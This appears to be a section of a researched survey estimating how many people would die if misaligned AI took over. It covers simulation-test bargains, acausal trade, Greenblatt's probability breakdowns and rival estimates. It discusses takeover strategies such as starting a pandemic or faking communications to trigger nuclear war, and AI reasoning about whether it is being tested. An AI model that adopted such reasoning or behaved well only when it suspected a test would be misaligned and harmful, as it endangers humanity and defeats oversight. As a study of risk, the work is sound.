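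An AI might not think this way either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even if an acausal decision theory maximises expected utility by its own standards, agents who follow it don't necessarily gain more resources. Training therefore may not favour such agents. An AI could be excellent at engineering and strategy and still see no reason to give up resources for something in a branch it can never reach.

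### The chance that it is all a test

Matolcsi prefers to describe his bargain in terms of simulations. A successful humanity would run many convincing simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. If an AI took over a simulated society and then changed its own code so that it would never harm the humans, the simulators would give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, it could expect at most a server to run on.

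An AI in the real world couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these tests. If it would lose one planet by sparing people in reality and gain ten by sparing them in a test, it does better to spare them whenever it thinks the chance that it's in a test is above one in 11. If it cared more about the delay than about the planet, the simulators could offer more. Matolcsi estimates that an AI delayed by a year would lose at most one part in 100 million of what it could otherwise reach, even if other civilisations were expanding towards it.

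Soares has argued that an AI could tell it was in the real world, for example because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation could. Matolcsi accepts this for simulations run with today's technology, but he thinks a civilisation with many galaxies could fool an AI that was only just clever enough to take over. To earn the reward, the AI would also have to make a binding commitment before it became clever enough to check whether it was in a simulation.

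*Alignment by default* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on anyone's promise. It starts from Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> for the share of sunlight an AI would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth. The essay argues that the AI would surely assign a higher probability than that to being in a simulation designed to test whether it would spare its creators. Later evidence that the world was real wouldn't change the AI's mind about sparing them, because such a test would be meant to catch an AI that stopped behaving well once it felt sure of that.

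One objection is that simulators could be testing for anything. A commenter suggests that they might be looking for the best design for a Dyson sphere, or that a larger AI might be running the simulation to find the most efficient way to get rid of humanity. The essay's author still thinks simulators would be more likely to reward mercy, but concedes that no one can know which possibilities should count for more.

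Let *q* be the chance that simulators would reward the AI for sparing people, *r* the chance that they would reward it for killing them, and *B* the size of the reward as a share of the AI's resources. The AI then gains by sparing people if

(*q* − *r*)*B* > *c*.

When *c* is below a billionth, the AI may spare everyone even if *q* is only slightly larger than *r*. But if *r* is slightly larger, the AI has a new reason to kill people, and any other small risk can also give it one. One commenter mentions the small chance that surviving humans would build a rival AI. An AI powerful enough to prevent that would risk less by sparing us.

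Friendly simulators seem more likely than hostile ones, because people who survived the arrival of AI would have a clear motive to run Matolcsi's test. These arguments are therefore a reason to doubt that an indifferent AI would certainly kill everyone. But they work only if the AI takes simulations seriously and guesses correctly what the simulators want, so they are weak support for expecting it to let people live.

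### Greenblatt's estimate

In his notes of September 2025, Greenblatt gives a single estimate that accounts for both trade and kindness. All his figures assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. The numbers are judgements, and he describes the notes as pretty low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years.

Greenblatt begins with the by-products of industry. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. He thinks there is a 20% chance that a small motive would fail, for instance because the AIs were impatient or competing with each other. But he also sees a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, and this brings the chance of failure down to about 15%. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is then

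0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%.

That leaves 28%. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly, so he settles on a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Averaging over all the possibilities, he expects industry to kill about 30% of people, with half of this coming from cases where everyone dies and half from cases where some people survive.

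He adds an 8% chance that the AIs kill many people because they actively want to kill them or do something as bad, including a 4% chance of extinction. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

The extinction risks add up to 15% + 4% + 5% = 24%, which he rounds to 25%. If one treats them as independent risks instead of adding them, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he thinks about 35% of people die. The expected share of people who die is therefore

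0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%,

or roughly half.

Greenblatt doesn't explain the 35%, but it roughly follows from his other figures. Industry kills about 16% of people on average when it doesn't cause extinction, and the takeover kills about 21% when it doesn't. If the two are independent, about 66% of people (0.84 × 0.79) survive both. Deaths from active hostility bring the share who die to slightly more than a third.

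In the comments, Greenblatt later gave a 35% chance, down from roughly 50%, that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping humans alive. That share would cover a delay of about six months. He also gave a 75% chance that trade would provide an equally strong reason, but only if the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome.

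If those conditions always held, and trade and care were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%, almost the same as before. If the conditions held only half the time, the chance would be about 59%. But trade and care aren't really independent. Greenblatt agrees that if humans, after reflection, wouldn't rescue other humans, this would be evidence against AIs being kind and against buyers being generous.

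He raised his estimate of the chance that industry kills more than half of all people from 25% to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If the extinction estimate also covers only industry, as it seems to, adding his earlier estimates for the other two causes brings the total chance of extinction to about a third.

### Deaths during the takeover

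A slight preference for human survival does much less to prevent deaths while the AI is still fighting for power. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of taking over without mass killing and a 91% chance if it starts a pandemic. The pandemic adds one percentage point to its chance of getting everything it wants. If the AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, that extra chance is worth ten million times as much to it as human survival. If it would give up a thousandth, the extra chance is still worth ten times as much. These numbers are invented, but Greenblatt agrees that human survival would probably have to be among the AI's top priorities to make much difference at this stage.

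Outside payments have the same weakness. Matolcsi would reduce his ten-planet reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed. He accepts that losing a few planets would mean almost nothing to an AI that could improve its chance of getting the whole universe.

The number of deaths therefore depends mainly on whether killing would help an AI. Christiano thinks weak AIs are the most likely to find it useful. They might have to carry out threats to make people back down, or have no other way to make sure that humans aren't dangerous. A very powerful AI could protect itself from humans with less than a trillionth of its resources. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely one of them would benefit from mass death.

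Some commenters on Greenblatt's notes think he is too optimistic here. One fears that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking human communications, and then rebuild with whatever robots and factories survived. This risky plan would be more attractive to an AI with a rival, because it might lose to the rival if it waited. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

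He also points out that human coups kill surprisingly few people. Commenters reply that coup leaders want a population to rule and fear foreign sanctions, while an AI that could do without human workers would have neither reason for restraint. That weakens the comparison, but Greenblatt notes that an AI slowly gaining influence could provoke a much stronger response by killing people early, and might gain almost nothing by killing them once it had won. It might also want to keep human allies for a while. For these reasons, even an indifferent AI might avoid mass killing, at least until it no longer needed to.

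### Rival estimates

Greenblatt has changed his estimates considerably. The table compares them with those of Christiano and of John Clark Levin, who has criticised Greenblatt's reasoning. None of the figures is based on measurement.

| Estimate | Assuming | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2023 | AI takeover | 50% chance that over 99% of people die, including a 33% chance that everyone does |
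| Greenblatt, 2023, revised | AI takeover | 40% chance that over half die, and 20% that over 99% do |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | AI takeover | 25% chance of extinction, and half of all people die on average |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| Levin | AI takeover | About 89% of people die on average |
| Levin | No assumption about takeover | 29% chance that everyone or nearly everyone dies or ends up in a zoo |

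Christiano's 50% is the chance of a disaster that kills billions, while Greenblatt's 50% is the average share of people who die across possible outcomes. A 50% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that half of people die would both give Greenblatt's figure.

Estimates also depend on whether they assume a takeover. Christiano has put the chance of a takeover at 22%, and the chance of a takeover that leads to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI at 11%. Someone could therefore quote his estimate of the danger as 11%, or as 50% if they assume a takeover happens. He warns that such numbers should be treated as having half a significant figure, and says he gives different ones on different days.

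Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He doubts that people would let an AI's industry boil the oceans without a desperate fight, which they would either win early or lose completely. Hospitals, power grids and armies can hold deaths down for a long time, but deaths can rise suddenly once they fail. He compares this to airliner crashes, which kill about half the passengers only at an unusual combination of speed and angle. He also thinks a rogue AI might be too irrational to calculate how little it would lose by sparing people.

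Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of the worst outcomes. He seems to get his 89% by counting the last two groups as takeovers. If half of people die on average in the middle group, the expected share of people killed in a takeover is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. On this reading, most cases in which few people die involve no takeover, and Levin is much more pessimistic than Greenblatt about how many people a takeover would kill.

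His argument about resistance is strongest for an AI that starts to wreck the Earth before it has secured its power, and weaker for one that already has total control and could move people into shelters whether or not they resisted. Greenblatt's average could also come from a mixture of cases in which few people die and cases in which nearly everyone does, so it doesn't require half of humanity to die in any one case.

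Arnold disagrees with Greenblatt about the motives themselves. He thinks the chance that trade would save people from something like death shouldn't be above 50%, and he would put it below 1% if he were sure of his reasoning. He thinks the chance that kindness would save them shouldn't be above about 25%. His own figure is much lower, partly because so many others might compete with people for an AI's concern. Still, he calls Greenblatt's revised 35% high but not crazy.

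The reader on Redwood's site puts the chance that an AI would have any such motive at no more than 10–15%. This includes about 1% for intrinsic care, 1% for trade with humans in other branches, and 5–10% for trade with aliens. Replacing the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with 12.5%, while keeping his 15% chance of failure, lowers the chance that a motive exists and is enough from 72% to about 11%. Industry would then kill a large fraction of people in almost 90% of takeovers, unless the AIs didn't want to expand.
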